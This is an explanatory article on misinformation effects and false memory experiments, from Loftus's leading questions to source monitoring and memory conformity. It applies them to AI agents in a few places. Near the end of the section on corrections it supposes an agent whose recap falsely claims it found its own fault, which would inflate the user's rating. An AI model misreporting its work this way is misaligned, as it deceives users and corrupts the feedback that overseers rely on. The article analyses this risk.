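# Misinformation effects and AI-induced false memories

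## What is the misinformation effect, and how is it measured?

The misinformation effect is a drop in how accurately a person reports an event, caused by misleading information they encounter afterwards. For example, a witness sees a car stop at a stop sign, reads a question an hour later that mentions a yield sign, and then reports having seen a yield sign. If the witness actually remembers seeing a yield sign, psychologists call this a false memory, which is a recollection of something that did not happen or that happened differently. Post-event information is anything, true or false, that a person hears, reads or sees about an event after it happens.

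The American psychologist Elizabeth Loftus began the modern experiments in the early 1970s with witnesses of crimes and accidents in mind. In *The history of an idea*, Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) trace the name "misinformation effect" to the late 1980s and estimate that many hundreds of studies have followed the standard procedure. The early experimenters put the false detail in a questionnaire or another witness's statement. In the last few years, researchers have also used chatbots and AI-edited images.

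### Memory as reconstruction

Psychologists divide remembering into encoding (taking an experience in), storage (keeping it) and retrieval (getting it back out), and errors can enter at each stage. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, sketched how this happens. A person perceives only a very small part of what is in view, so the stored memory is incomplete. Information that arrives later can join it in storage. When asked about the event, the person regenerates an image from both sources and answers from that image.

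The idea that people rebuild the past when they recall it is older than research on the misinformation effect. Frederic Bartlett, a British psychologist, gave English participants a Native American folk story called "The War of the Ghosts" and had them reproduce it after longer and longer delays. In the story, warriors in canoes take a young man along to a fight, and he comes to realise that his companions are ghosts. Bartlett's *Remembering* includes one participant's version from 20 hours after the reading, in which the canoes have become a boat. A second young man, who in the original stays behind because he might be killed and his relatives do not know where he is, now declines to go "on the ground of family ties". The ghosts have become the enemy, as a reader of English adventure stories would expect.

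Bartlett (1932), in *Remembering*, concluded that recall is "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction", which people build from a few surviving details and their attitude to everything else they have experienced. He also recorded cases of detailed, accurate recall, and late in life he denied ever having implied that literal retrieval was impossible. His evidence was loose, since he relied on reading individual transcripts and had no comparison group. The distortions in his readers' recall of the story came from what they knew before reading it. Loftus's experiments dealt with information that people encounter afterwards, which is more practical to test because an experimenter can give it to some participants and withhold it from others.

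### The three-stage experiment

In the usual experiment, participants watch an event as a film or a series of slides. They then read a questionnaire or narrative about it, which for some of them contains a false detail. Finally, they take a memory test and are told to answer only from the original event. *False memories in forensic psychology* describes the standard test as a choice between the original detail and the false one that replaced it in the misleading text. The control group, whose errors provide the baseline, goes through the same stages but receives no misleading information. Its text might mention "a traffic sign" where the misleading text mentions a yield sign.

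Timings and materials vary considerably between studies. In *Age Differences in False Memories Induced by Misinformation*, participants viewed 50 images per event for 4.5 seconds each, took a one-hour break, and then read narratives that the researchers attributed to another participant. Ten minutes later, they took a test with three answer options per question instead of two.

The measure itself is a subtraction:

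misinformation effect = accuracy of the control group − accuracy of the misled group

Suppose 200 people watch a film of a thief in a green jacket. Half then read a summary that mentions "a jacket", and the other half read one that mentions "a brown jacket". When everyone has to pick green or brown, 80 of the 100 controls and 55 of the 100 misled participants choose green. The misinformation effect is the difference in accuracy, which is 25 percentage points. The false-memory rate is the share of tested false details that participants report remembering. It is at most 45% in the misled group and at most 20% in the control group, because some answers on a forced choice are guesses. The misled group's rate has to be compared with the control group's, since about 20 in 100 people would have picked brown without reading the false detail.

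Guessing accounts for that baseline. If 60 of the controls remember the jacket and the other 40 pick at random, about 20 of the 40 will choose green, for a total of 80. A group that remembered nothing would score around 50%. So when a misled group scores well below 50%, forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, and something has drawn them towards the false answer.

The choice of comparison group can also inflate the result. Psychologists sometimes use a third group, called the consistent condition, whose summary correctly mentions the detail, in this case "a green jacket". If 90 of its 100 members chose green, the misled participants would look 35 points worse than this group, but ten of those points would come from the reminder having helped the third group. This comparison is legitimate, but it measures a different quantity from the misinformation effect as defined above. The most famous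 numbers in the field come from this kind of comparison.

### Leading questions

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, studied leading questions, whose wording suggests an answer or assumes an unestablished fact. In their first experiment, 45 students watched seven short films of traffic accidents and filled in a questionnaire after each. The question about the cars' speed varied only in its verb, and nine students received each version. Students who were asked "About how fast were the cars going when they smashed into each other?" estimated 40.8 miles per hour on average. The average was 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

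The wording of the question affected students' estimates far more than the cars' actual speeds, which they judged very poorly. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. On average, students estimated 37.7 mph for the 20 mph crash, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for the two 40 mph crashes.

None of this establishes that anyone's memory had changed. Loftus and Palmer pointed out that a student torn between 30 and 40 could have chosen based on the verb. They reasoned that if "smashed" had made people remember a more severe accident, they might also remember other things that go with a severe accident. So for the second experiment they showed 150 students a film of less than a minute that included a four-second multiple-car accident. They asked fifty students the speed question with "smashed" and fifty with "hit". They didn't ask the remaining fifty, the control group, about speed.

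A week later the students came back and, without seeing the film again, answered ten new questions. One was whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen of the fifty students in the "smashed" group (32%) said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group (14%) and six in the control group (12%). The word "smashed" therefore added 20 percentage points to the control rate, while "hit" added 2. Retellings tend to leave out that about two thirds of the "smashed" group still answered correctly.

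Perhaps those students only remembered giving a high speed estimate and inferred that there must have been glass. Loftus and Palmer tested for this by comparing students who had given similar estimates. The difference between the two verbs shrank from 18 points to about 12, so the speed estimates explained some of the effect but not most of it. They proposed that memory of a complex event combines what the person perceived at the time with what others supplied afterwards, and that the two merge over time until the person can't tell which source a detail came from. Later researchers called this judgment about where a detail came from "source monitoring".

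The word "smashed" is loaded but hardly false, since the cars did hit each other. Loftus made this point the following year and moved on to questions that presupposed something plainly false. A presupposition is a condition that has to hold for a question to make sense. Anyone who answers a question about how fast a car was going "when it passed the barn" has implicitly accepted that there was a barn, even though nobody said whether one existed.

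In one of Loftus's four experiments, 150 students watched a videotape of a car accident that showed no barn. Half were then asked a question that mentioned a barn, and the other half were asked the same question without the barn. A week later, 17.3% of the first half (13 people) reported having seen a barn, against 2.7% of the second (2 people). Another experiment tested memory for a number. Participants watched a film of eight demonstrators bursting into a classroom, then answered a question that referred to either "the four demonstrators" or "the twelve". A week later, the two groups recalled an average of 6.40 and 8.85 demonstrators, respectively. Only a tenth of each group gave the exact number from the question, and when Loftus removed those people the averages were still 6.67 and 8.50, so the others' recollections had also shifted part of the way toward the number in their question.

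It could still be that the bare word "barn" did the work, by leaving a vague sense of having come across a barn somewhere. Loftus checked this with three groups of 50, who watched a film, shot from inside a car, of a collision with a baby carriage. One group answered questions that presupposed five things absent from the film ("Did you see the children getting on the school bus?"). A second group answered direct questions about the same things ("Did you see a school bus in the film?"). The controls answered only filler questions. A week later everyone got the direct questions, and the percentages who said yes were these:

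| Item absent from the film | Control group | Direct question earlier | False presupposition earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| Truck at the beginning | 0 | 8 | 22 |
| Center line on the country road | 8 | 14 | 26 |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26 | 36 | 54 |
| Barn | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Average | 8.4 | 15.6 | 29.2 |

Asking directly about the object made a difference too small for Loftus to distinguish from chance, while presupposing the object more than tripled the false reports. The row for the woman shows why control groups matter. A man pushed the carriage, but a quarter of the controls reported a woman without any suggestion, presumably because they expected one, as Bartlett would have predicted. Without a control group, an experimenter would have reported a 54% false-memory rate, nearly half of which was not caused by the suggestion.

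Accurate post-event information also affects what people report remembering. In the remaining experiment of the four, a car really did run a stop sign. When an earlier question had mentioned the sign, 53% of participants later said they had seen it, compared with 35% when the question had not. The question may have reminded some of the additional people of a sign they had noticed, while others may have learned about the sign from the question itself. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* treats the misinformation effect as one type of a wider post-event information effect because people can believe they remember a detail that they actually learned later, even when the detail is true.

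### The stop sign and the yield sign

All of these tests were verbal, so the questions might have left a verbal trace without changing the picture in memory. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, therefore tested people with pictures. Across five experiments and a pilot, 1,242 participants saw slides of an accident. In most of the experiments, the slides showed a red Datsun reaching a corner, turning right and knocking down a pedestrian. Half of the participants saw a stop sign at the corner and half saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions. The seventeenth asked some participants whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign", and for others it mentioned a yield sign instead.

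The pilot used a yes-or-no test, which worked poorly. Misled participants said yes to the slide they had seen 71% of the time and to the slide they had not seen 70% of the time. The two slides looked so alike that many people seem not to have noticed the difference. After that, the experimenters showed the two slides side by side and made participants choose between them.

In the first full experiment, with 195 students, 75% chose the right slide when the question had named the sign they saw, and 41% did when it had named the other one. People usually quote these figures, but the 34-point gap compares misleading information with consistent information, so it includes any effect of the correct reminder. The 41% is more informative because it is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the question pulled people towards the wrong sign. That difference was only just large enough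 to be significant on a one-sided test.

The second experiment measured the misinformation effect itself by including a third group, who read only that the car had stopped "at the intersection". Of the 30 people in each group, 21 chose correctly after consistent information, 19 after neutral information and 13 after misleading information. The effect is control accuracy minus misled accuracy, 63% − 43%, or 20 percentage points. That is a difference of six people, too few to rule out chance on its own. The fifth experiment provides firmer evidence. Eighty participants saw slides of a different accident, with four critical objects such as a pair of skis leaning against a tree. They then read a description, supposedly by someone who had studied the slides at length, that got some of the objects wrong. They picked the right slide 70.8% of the time for objects that the description had left alone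 and 55.3% for objects that it had changed. This effect of 15.5 points is less than half of the well-known 34-point difference.

The third experiment was the largest, with 648 students and delays of up to a week between slides and test. Misleading information again lowered accuracy below that of the control group. The control group's accuracy had fallen to chance after two days, which shows how weak memory for a roadside sign is. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated this experiment online, using an accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto and statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than controls. The finding still holds nearly fifty years later, but psychologists dispute whether the misleading detail changes the memory itself or only the answer.

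A preprint meta-analysis, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, pooled 480 studies with 59,079 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.735. The statistic g is the difference between the control and misled groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a value of 0.735 means that about three quarters of controls do better than the average misled participant. Individual results vary very widely around the average effect, and the meta-analysts suggest that the term "misinformation effect" may cover a family of related phenomena. They also found larger effects where the control group was more accurate, which makes sense because people who never took in a detail have little accuracy to lose.

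### Details, whole events and confidence

Nearly everything so far concerns a detail of an event that the participant witnessed. The false detail may replace a real one (a yield sign for a stop sign) or add something to the scene (a barn). Researchers have also tried to plant memories of entire childhood events that never happened, which is much harder. Figures from one kind of study should not be applied to the other, because misremembering a road sign doesn't show that a person would remember an entire event that never happened.

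Raw error rates are also hard to compare across different kinds of test. A control participant who has forgotten a sign must still choose one of two slides and will be wrong half the time, while one who does not remember a barn can answer no. That is why 37% of controls erred on the traffic sign in the second experiment of 1978 and under 3% erred on the barn. The difference from the control group is therefore safer to compare across studies.

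Someone who picks the yield sign and is sure of it has what most people would call a false memory, and is likely to act on it or persuade others of it, whereas someone who is unsure has only made a mistake on a test. In the third experiment, Loftus and colleagues had participants rate their confidence in each choice from 1 (sure) to 3 (a guess). Confidence loosely tracked accuracy overall, with an average rating of 1.92 for correct answers and 2.18 for wrong ones. But participants who got the misleading question just before the test were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Asking people how sure they were would therefore have been a misleading way to sort good recollections from bad when the false detail was fresh.

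### Chatbots and agents

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation, now usually using such a model. An agent is a system in which the model also works towards a user's goal over many steps, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages. In training on user ratings, developers collect users' scores and adjust the model so that it more often behaves in the ways that scored well. Suppose an agent does some work on Monday and the user discusses it with the agent on Thursday. Monday's work is the event, and the agent's account of it on Thursday, right or wrong, is post-event information. If the user scores the work after that conversation, the score may reflect both the work and the agent's account of it.

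## Does misleading information change the memory or only the answer?

A person who saw a stop sign, read about a yield sign and then chose the yield sign could have reached that answer in several ways, only some of which involve damage to the memory of the stop sign. Whether the memory was damaged matters most when someone tries to correct the error, because a correction can bring back the original memory only if it still exists.

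Many experiments on this question use slides of a man putting a calculator under a hammer in his toolbox. Some participants then read a text that mentions a screwdriver instead of a hammer, and some of them later say the tool was a screwdriver.

### Five ways to arrive at the screwdriver

Psychologists call the stored record of an experience a trace. If the text overwrites the trace, the screwdriver permanently replaces the hammer in memory.

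The original memory and the misleading information might also blend into a single memory that matches neither. In Loftus's experiment with the classroom demonstrators, people's estimates moved only part of the way towards the number in the question, as blending predicts. But someone who half remembers eight people and has just read "twelve" might choose ten as a compromise, and the average would look the same.

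The memory of the hammer may instead survive but become harder to retrieve. Psychologists call this retroactive interference. For example, after someone changes a password, the new one may come to mind first and block the old one, which may still resurface a day later. Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994), in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, use "memory impairment" for both a changed trace and one that is harder to retrieve, because in either case the text has made the person less able to remember the hammer.

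In source confusion, the person remembers the screwdriver but thinks it was in the slides, when it came from the text. Their memory of the hammer may still be intact.

Finally, the person may never have stored the hammer in memory, since few people look closely at the contents of a stranger's toolbox. If the text then mentions a screwdriver, and the person has no reason to doubt it, "screwdriver" is a reasonable answer. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) illustrate this and similar possibilities with a witness named Mike. He may have missed the hammer and remembered the later mention of a screwdriver. He may remember both tools but trust the later information more than what he saw. Or he may remember neither and guess. In none of these cases has the text harmed his memory of the hammer.

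These explanations can all be true at once, of different people or of different details in the same person's memory.

### McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test

Until the mid-1980s, most researchers took the misinformation effect as evidence that misleading information impairs memory. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza challenged this in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events* (1985), arguing that the standard test, which asks people to choose between the original detail and the suggested one, would produce the effect even if the misleading text had impaired nobody's memory.

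For example, suppose 100 controls and 100 misled participants see a hammer. In each group, 40 people remember it and 60 never took it in. On the standard test, everyone chooses between hammer and screwdriver. The 40 controls who remember the hammer choose it, and the other 60 must guess. About 30 of them guess right, so the control group scores about 70.

In the misled group, the same 40 people remember the hammer and choose it. Suppose that 40 of the 60 who missed it remember the screwdriver from the text and choose that. The other 20 remember neither tool and guess, and ten of them are right. The misled group scores 50, so there is a misinformation effect of 20 percentage points even though no one's memory was damaged. The assumption that two thirds remember the suggestion is realistic, because participants in the three experiments by Belli and colleagues described below reported the suggested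 details between 64% and 71% of the time.

Some of the 40 who remember the hammer may also defer to the text, because they trust it more than their own memory or because they think the experimenter wants them to. If ten of them did, the misled group's score would fall to 40 and the effect would grow to 30 points, even though all 40 would still remember the hammer.

Now suppose instead that the text does erase memories. Of the 40 people who had stored the hammer, 20 lose that memory and choose the screwdriver, while the other 20 still remember the hammer and answer correctly. For simplicity, the 60 who missed the hammer ignore the text and guess, so 30 of them are right. The group's score is 20 + 30, which is again 50. The standard test alone therefore can't show whether the text erased half of the stored memories or none of them.

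McCloskey and Zaragoza's solution was to take the suggested detail off the test. Their participants chose between the original detail and a new one that had appeared in neither the slides nor the text, such as a hammer and a wrench. Someone who believes in the screwdriver can't choose it, so belief in the text no longer pulls anyone towards a particular answer. People who remember the hammer will pick it, including those who would have deferred to the text, and everyone else has to guess. The example then comes out like this:

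| Group of 100 | Correct on the standard test (hammer or screwdriver) | Correct on the modified test (hammer or wrench) |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 70 | 70 |
| Misled, no memories damaged | 50 | 70 |
| Misled, 20 memories of the hammer erased | 50 | 60 |

In a series of experiments, McCloskey and Zaragoza found no difference between misled participants and controls on the modified test. They concluded that misleading information changes only what people report, not their memory of the original event.

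Their result provides little evidence about whether people sincerely believe they saw the screwdriver. Someone who never noticed the hammer, read about a screwdriver and now pictures it lying in the toolbox has a false memory by any ordinary standard, even though the text didn't erase any memory. So a misleading text might leave old memories intact and still create false ones. The modified test checks for damage to the old memory and gives people who believe they saw the screwdriver no way to report it.

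### What the modified test can miss

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The fate of memory*, replied that the no-impairment view was plausible but that the modified test might be too insensitive to rule out an effect on memory. In the last row of the table, for example, the text has erased 20 memories, but the score falls by only ten points because half of the people who lost the hammer guess it correctly. If the text erased four memories in a hundred, the score would fall by two points, and an experimenter would need thousands of answers to distinguish that drop from chance. Loftus and colleagues also defended the standard test as appropriate for some questions about misinformation, even if it can't show what happens to the original memory.

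The modified test may also miss impairment when the original memory survives but has become harder to retrieve. On the standard test, a person who thinks of the screwdriver finds it among the options and stops searching. The modified test leaves out the screwdriver, so the person has to keep searching and may eventually remember the hammer, which would hide the impairment. Belli and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment by Loftus and others that fits this idea. Participants took longer to choose the correct detail on the modified test when the text had contradicted it.

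Other researchers later found misinformation effects on the modified test, though not reliably. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, combined the studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that the effect can occur on this test. It tended to appear in studies where participants recognised the original details well. It appeared mainly in experiments with prominent details and three to seven days between event and test, and rarely in those with details at the edge of the picture and a delay of under half an hour.

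### Belli's yes-or-no test

Robert Belli tried another way of separating acceptance of misleading information from damage to the original memory in *Influences of misleading postevent information* (1989). He asked about one tool at a time instead of offering two. For some details the question named the original item ("Was there a hammer?"), and for others it named a new one ("Was there a wrench?").

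Of the same 100 controls, the 40 who remember the hammer answer both kinds of question correctly and the other 60 guess, so the group gets about 70 right on each. In the misled group, the 40 people who missed the hammer and accepted the screwdriver say no to both the hammer and the wrench, which is wrong for the hammer and right for the wrench. The misled group therefore gets 50 right on the hammer, 20 fewer than the controls, and 90 right on the wrench, 20 more. If accepting the misinformation is the only effect, the gain on new items cancels the loss on original ones.

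Suppose the text has also erased the memory of the hammer in 20 of the people who had stored it, and they too now believe the tool was a screwdriver. They now answer wrongly about the hammer but still answer correctly about the wrench. The hammer score falls to 30 and the wrench score stays at 90, so the loss is now twice the gain.

Belli found that misled participants lost more accuracy on the original items than they gained on the new ones, so acceptance could not explain the whole effect. He called the remainder "misinformation interference". His test doesn't show whether this interference came from memory impairment or from people who remembered both tools but wrongly thought the slides had shown the screwdriver, and so rejected the hammer.

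### Telling participants that the text was wrong

D. Stephen Lindsay tested this more directly in *Misleading suggestions can impair eyewitnesses' ability to remember event details* (1990). Before the test, he truthfully told participants that the text they had read contained no correct answers to the questions. Participants who knew that the screwdriver came from the text therefore had good reason to leave it out, and no reason to repeat it out of trust in the text or a wish to please the experimenter. Participants still reported suggested details as things they had seen when Lindsay had made the slides and the text hard to tell apart. They mostly avoided this mistake when the two were easy to tell apart, but still recalled fewer of the original details that the text had contradicted.

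Belli and colleagues combined the warning with a test that let people give both answers. In their first experiment, 72 students saw the toolbox slides, read the text and then heard that it was mostly accurate but contained some errors. For each object, they wrote down everything they remembered from either source. They could list both hammer and screwdriver, so remembering one gave them no reason to withhold the other. They recalled 47.2% of the original details that the text had not contradicted and 36.8% of those it had.

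Guessing could still explain part of this gap. A participant who remembers the screwdriver can write that down, while a control who remembers nothing may guess and occasionally be right. To measure this, the experimenters tested 36 more people with the critical objects missing from the slides. Guessing would have given the controls 7.8% correct answers and the misled participants 2.8%, a difference equal to about half of the ten-point gap. When the experimenters excluded the objects that people guessed most often, along with two that hardly anyone recalled, the gap in the main experiment remained, at 49.0% against 36.5%.

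The third experiment, with 288 students, dealt with guessing more thoroughly. Each student saw slides that included some of the critical objects and left out others, so the experimenters could measure a guessing rate for every condition. Those rates were around 7% and did not differ reliably. When the objects had been in the slides, students recalled a little over a third of them in the control conditions and about a quarter after misleading information. The experimenters also checked whether a neutral mention, such as "a tool", had refreshed the controls' memory and so exaggerated the effect of misleading information. Students who read nothing about the object recalled it about as often as those who read the neutral mention.

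This is the best evidence here that misinformation makes real memories harder to recall, but it is not overwhelming. The decisive comparison was whether misinformation lowered recall by more than it lowered guessing. The difference was statistically significant when the experimenters analysed the results by object, but not when they analysed them by student. The result also doesn't show whether the memories were lost or only inaccessible. No recall test can prove that a memory has been erased, because a better cue might have brought it back.

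### Source monitoring

In the second of those experiments, 77 high school students answered two questions about each object, one about what the slides had shown and one about what the text had mentioned. They had been told very clearly that the text contained misleading suggestions. Even so, in 33 of their 103 reports of a suggested detail (32%), they said it had appeared in the slides. Most of the students who made this error correctly said they had read about the object but incorrectly said they had also seen it.

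The students reported the suggested detail as something they had seen in the slides for 21% of the objects that the text had misdescribed, compared with 6% of the objects that it had described neutrally, where the same answer could only be a guess. The misleading descriptions therefore raised the rate by 15 percentage points, even though the students knew that the text was unreliable and could leave the space blank.

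*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a theory that explains such errors. In this theory, memories don't include a record of their source, so a person who remembers a screwdriver has to work out where the memory came from using its qualities, such as how much colour and visual detail it has, whether it comes with a sense of place, and whether it fits with other things from the same occasion. People usually do this quickly and without noticing, but they can also do it slowly, by asking themselves whether the memory makes sense and what else they were doing at the time.

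The method usually works because seeing something tends to leave more visual detail in memory than reading about it. It fails when the two kinds of memory are alike. Someone who reads that a man hid a calculator under a screwdriver may picture the scene, including the room and the man from the slides. Later, the person remembers the screwdriver in that setting, with a good deal of visual detail, and concludes that it was in the slides. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives the everyday example of a person deciding whether they took their medicine or only thought about taking it.

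According to this theory, a person can hold a false memory without having lost a true one. The theory can also explain why results vary with the test. If the test asks only whether a screwdriver sounds familiar, a person may say yes without considering where the familiarity came from. Separate questions about the slides and the text make the person consider the source, but people can still get it wrong, as the high school students did.

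### Reconsolidation

Animal research suggests a possible biological mechanism for overwriting. New memories are fragile at first and become stable over the following hours, a process called consolidation. In *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval* (2000), Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux tested whether recalling an old memory makes it fragile again. They taught rats that a tone came before a shock. A day later they played the tone again and injected the amygdala, a brain area involved in fear, with a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. These rats later showed much less fear of the tone, while rats that got the drug without the reminder stayed afraid.

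This second round of stabilising is called reconsolidation. If human memories for events work the same way, talking about an event might make the memory of it changeable, and whatever a person hears in the next few hours could become part of that memory. An ordinary conversation about the past prompts people to recall an event and then gives them new information about it.

Some human experiments fit this prediction. In *Reconsolidation of Episodic Memories* (2007), Almut Hupbach and colleagues had people learn a set of objects and, two days later, a second set. People who were reminded of the first session just before learning the second set later mixed objects from the second set into their recall of the first. People without the reminder rarely did. In *Impairing existing declarative memory in humans by disrupting reconsolidation* (2013), Jason Chan and Jessica LaPaglia found that people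 who recalled a film before hearing a misleading account of it were later worse at recognising the original details.

Neither result requires the original memory to have been rewritten. Per Sederberg and colleagues (2011) reproduced Hupbach's pattern with a computer model in which the reminder ties the new objects to the setting of the first session, so the person confuses the two sets even though the original memory is unchanged. Tom Hardwicke, Mahdi Taqi and David Shanks ran seven experiments for *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation* (2016), starting with an attempt to replicate a well-known demonstration with finger-tapping sequences, and did not find the impairment that reconsolidation theory predicts.

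An animal's memory may still exist when it no longer shows in behaviour. In *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, Tomás Ryan and colleagues (2015) gave mice a drug of the kind used in reconsolidation studies, and the mice stopped showing a fear they had learned. The fear returned when the researchers used light to switch on the brain cells that had been active during the learning. Reconsolidation makes overwriting biologically conceivable, but research on it has not shown that a misleading sentence overwrites a person's memory of an event.

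### What a correction can recover

The rival accounts differ most clearly in what should happen when a person learns that the later information was wrong. For this comparison to work, the correction has to leave out the right answer, because someone who hears "it wasn't a screwdriver, it was a hammer" can repeat "hammer" whether or not any memory of it survives.

| What the misleading text did | Expected result of hearing only that the text was wrong |
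|---|---|
| Overwrote the memory | The person may drop the screwdriver but cannot recall the hammer |
| Blended with the memory | The person cannot separate the original from the mixture |
| Made the memory harder to reach | The hammer may come back with more time or a better cue |
| Led the person to confuse sources | The person can recover the hammer if it is still in memory, but may keep believing the screwdriver was in the slides |
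| Filled a gap where nothing was stored | The person drops the screwdriver and has nothing to replace it |

Lindsay gave his participants this kind of correction when he told them that the text contained no correct answers. Belli and colleagues only warned their students that some details in the text were wrong, without saying which. The errors the students still made therefore show the limits of a general warning, and a correction that named the screwdriver might have worked better.

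Whether the old memory survives matters less to someone rating past work than to a psychologist. Suppose an agent breaks a user's spreadsheet on Monday and repairs it after she complains. On Thursday the agent writes in its recap that it found and fixed the fault. The user may have lost the memory of complaining, or she may still have it but not think of it in the few seconds she spends on the score. She may picture the agent finding the fault because she has just read that it did, or she may have paid little attention on Monday and trust the recap. In each case she would rate the agent as if it had found its own mistake, so the score could be too high even if her memory of Monday is intact. This is an inference, because the experiments above tested memory for objects in slides and did not involve ratings.

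A surviving memory helps only if something brings it to mind before the user gives her rating. If she gives the rating on Thursday and remembers on Friday that she was the one who noticed the fault, the rating stays wrong unless she changes it.

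## When are people misled, and how much do warnings help?

Most participants in the broken-glass and barn experiments resisted the suggestion. Whether someone accepts a false detail often depends on whether they notice that it contradicts what they saw. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus found in 1986 that people who read a misleading text slowly were more likely to catch its errors and less likely to repeat them. According to *Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation*, some people notice the conflict but still go along with the text because they trust it more than their own memories.

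### Old memories and small details

A contradiction is harder to notice once the memory of the event has faded. In the third stop-sign experiment, Loftus and colleagues asked some students the misleading question straight after the slides and others just before the test, up to a week later. The late question misled students more. Faded memory may not be the only reason, because the late question also came close to the test, when the false detail was still fresh. The user's memory would be old and the recap fresh if an agent sent a recap on Thursday of work it did on Monday and then immediately asked the user for a score.

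People are harder to mislead about details they paid attention to. In 1979 Loftus showed people slides of a thief stealing a red wallet, then gave some of them a text that called the wallet brown. Nearly everyone still said it was red. Catching this error also made people less likely to accept subtler false details from the same text, so one obvious mistake can make readers more wary.

### When another person supplies the detail

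Outside the laboratory, false details often come from other witnesses. Wright, Memon and colleagues, in *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, cite a survey of witnesses at police line-ups. Most had seen the crime with other people present, and over half of these witnesses had discussed it with them. They also describe three employees who were present when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Two of them first thought he had been alone, but changed their minds after talking to the third, who confidently remembered an accomplice. The FBI now thinks the supposed accomplice was an innocent customer who rented a different truck the next day.

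Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory conformity*, showed pairs of people different videos of the same crime. Each video contained details that the other lacked. Some pairs discussed the crime before each person took a recall test alone, while the control pairs had no discussion. Of the witnesses who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail that they had picked up from their partner and could not have seen. This figure is a share of people, so it shouldn't be compared with a false-memory rate, which is a share of details.

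The figure also includes people who had no false memory. A witness may repeat a partner's claim to avoid an argument, or because the partner seems more likely to be right. Wright and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman that shows both motives. Participants had to pick a culprit from a line-up alongside an actor who worked for the experimenters and chose wrongly. When the task was easy, people knowingly agreed with the wrong choice more often if they thought the results were only pilot data than if they thought police and courts would use them. When it was hard, the higher stakes made them agree more, because they wanted to be right and did not trust their own memories.

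In other cases the witness comes to remember seeing the partner's detail. In a 2007 experiment, Gabbert, Memon and Wright asked witnesses to circle anything in their own accounts that they had heard from their partner but did not remember seeing. The witnesses circled about half of the wrongly recalled items and said they remembered the other half from the event itself. If their reports were accurate, counting every repeated error as a false memory would have given about twice the true number.

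### A partner who is always wrong

In 2001, Henry Roediger, Michelle Meade and Erik Bergman gave the experimenter more control over the conversation by replacing the second witness with a confederate. The participant and the confederate looked at six household scenes, such as a kitchen and a bedroom, and then took turns recalling objects from them. The confederate mentioned some objects that were not there, such as a toaster. When participants later recalled the scenes alone, they reported the suggested objects more often than controls did. The effect was larger when they had seen each scene for 15 seconds rather than a minute.

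*The influences of partner accuracy and partner memory ability* (Numbers, Meade and Perga, 2014) used this method to test whether people notice that a partner is unreliable. In the first experiment, with 72 students, the confederate named 36 objects, of which none, a third, two thirds or all were false. To keep the comparison fair, the experimenters counted the same 12 false objects in every group. Controls, whose partner made no mistakes, wrongly recalled 15% of them. Students whose partner was wrong a third of the time recalled 38%, and those whose partner was wrong every time recalled 32%. The difference between those two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

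Students with the very inaccurate partner did not rate that partner as less credible, and they were no less willing to work with the same person again for a $50 reward that depended on the partner's accuracy. In a second experiment, watching the partner do very badly on a related memory task did not reduce false memories. Only watching the partner fail at a practice round of the same task reduced them, but only on a recognition test, where people judged listed objects, and not when they had to recall the objects themselves.

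Expectations also contributed to false recall. After hearing from the partner who was wrong a third of the time, students recalled 51% of the false objects that were typical of the room and 25% of the less typical ones. Controls, who heard no suggestions, wrongly recalled 23% and 6%. The partner therefore added 28 points for typical objects and 19 for less typical ones. This 9-point difference is much smaller than the 26-point difference in the raw figures, and it could have been due to chance.

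Participants do take credibility into account when given a reason to. In a 1980 experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw, the misinformation effect practically disappeared when the false details came from a lawyer representing a driver in the accident. People also give more weight to a partner who sounds confident or who they believe had longer to look. *Social contagion of memory in young and older adults* (2011) found that suggestions from older confederates had less influence than those from young ones. In that thesis and the lawyer experiment, participants could judge the source before checking any details. The students in the experiments by Numbers and colleagues could judge the source only by its errors, which they first had to notice. A user who cannot check an agent's account of its work is in a similar position, although a label saying that an AI wrote the account might change how much she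 trusts it.

In *Explorations in the social contagion of memory* (2002), Meade and Roediger found that false recall and false recognition both rose the more often participants encountered a suggestion. On a test that asked about sources, a confederate in the room also misled participants more than a simulated one did.

The evidence on age is mixed. *Misinformation Effect in Older versus Younger Adults* (Wylie, Patihis and colleagues, 2014) combined earlier studies and found that older adults were more susceptible to misleading information, and that their susceptibility increased with age. But Gabbert and colleagues found no such difference between people aged 18 to 30 and people aged 60 to 80 after a discussion with another witness.

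### Hearing that an answer was right

Confirmatory feedback, which tells people that their answer was right, can change how they judge their own memories even though it adds no detail about the event. Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed this in 1998. Their participants watched a security video and then tried to identify the man in it from photographs that did not include him, so every choice was wrong. The experimenter told some of them that they had identified the suspect. Compared with people who heard nothing, they later said that they had been more certain when they chose, had seen the man better and had paid more attention. The feedback came after they had chosen, so it could not have improved how they watched the video or made their choice.

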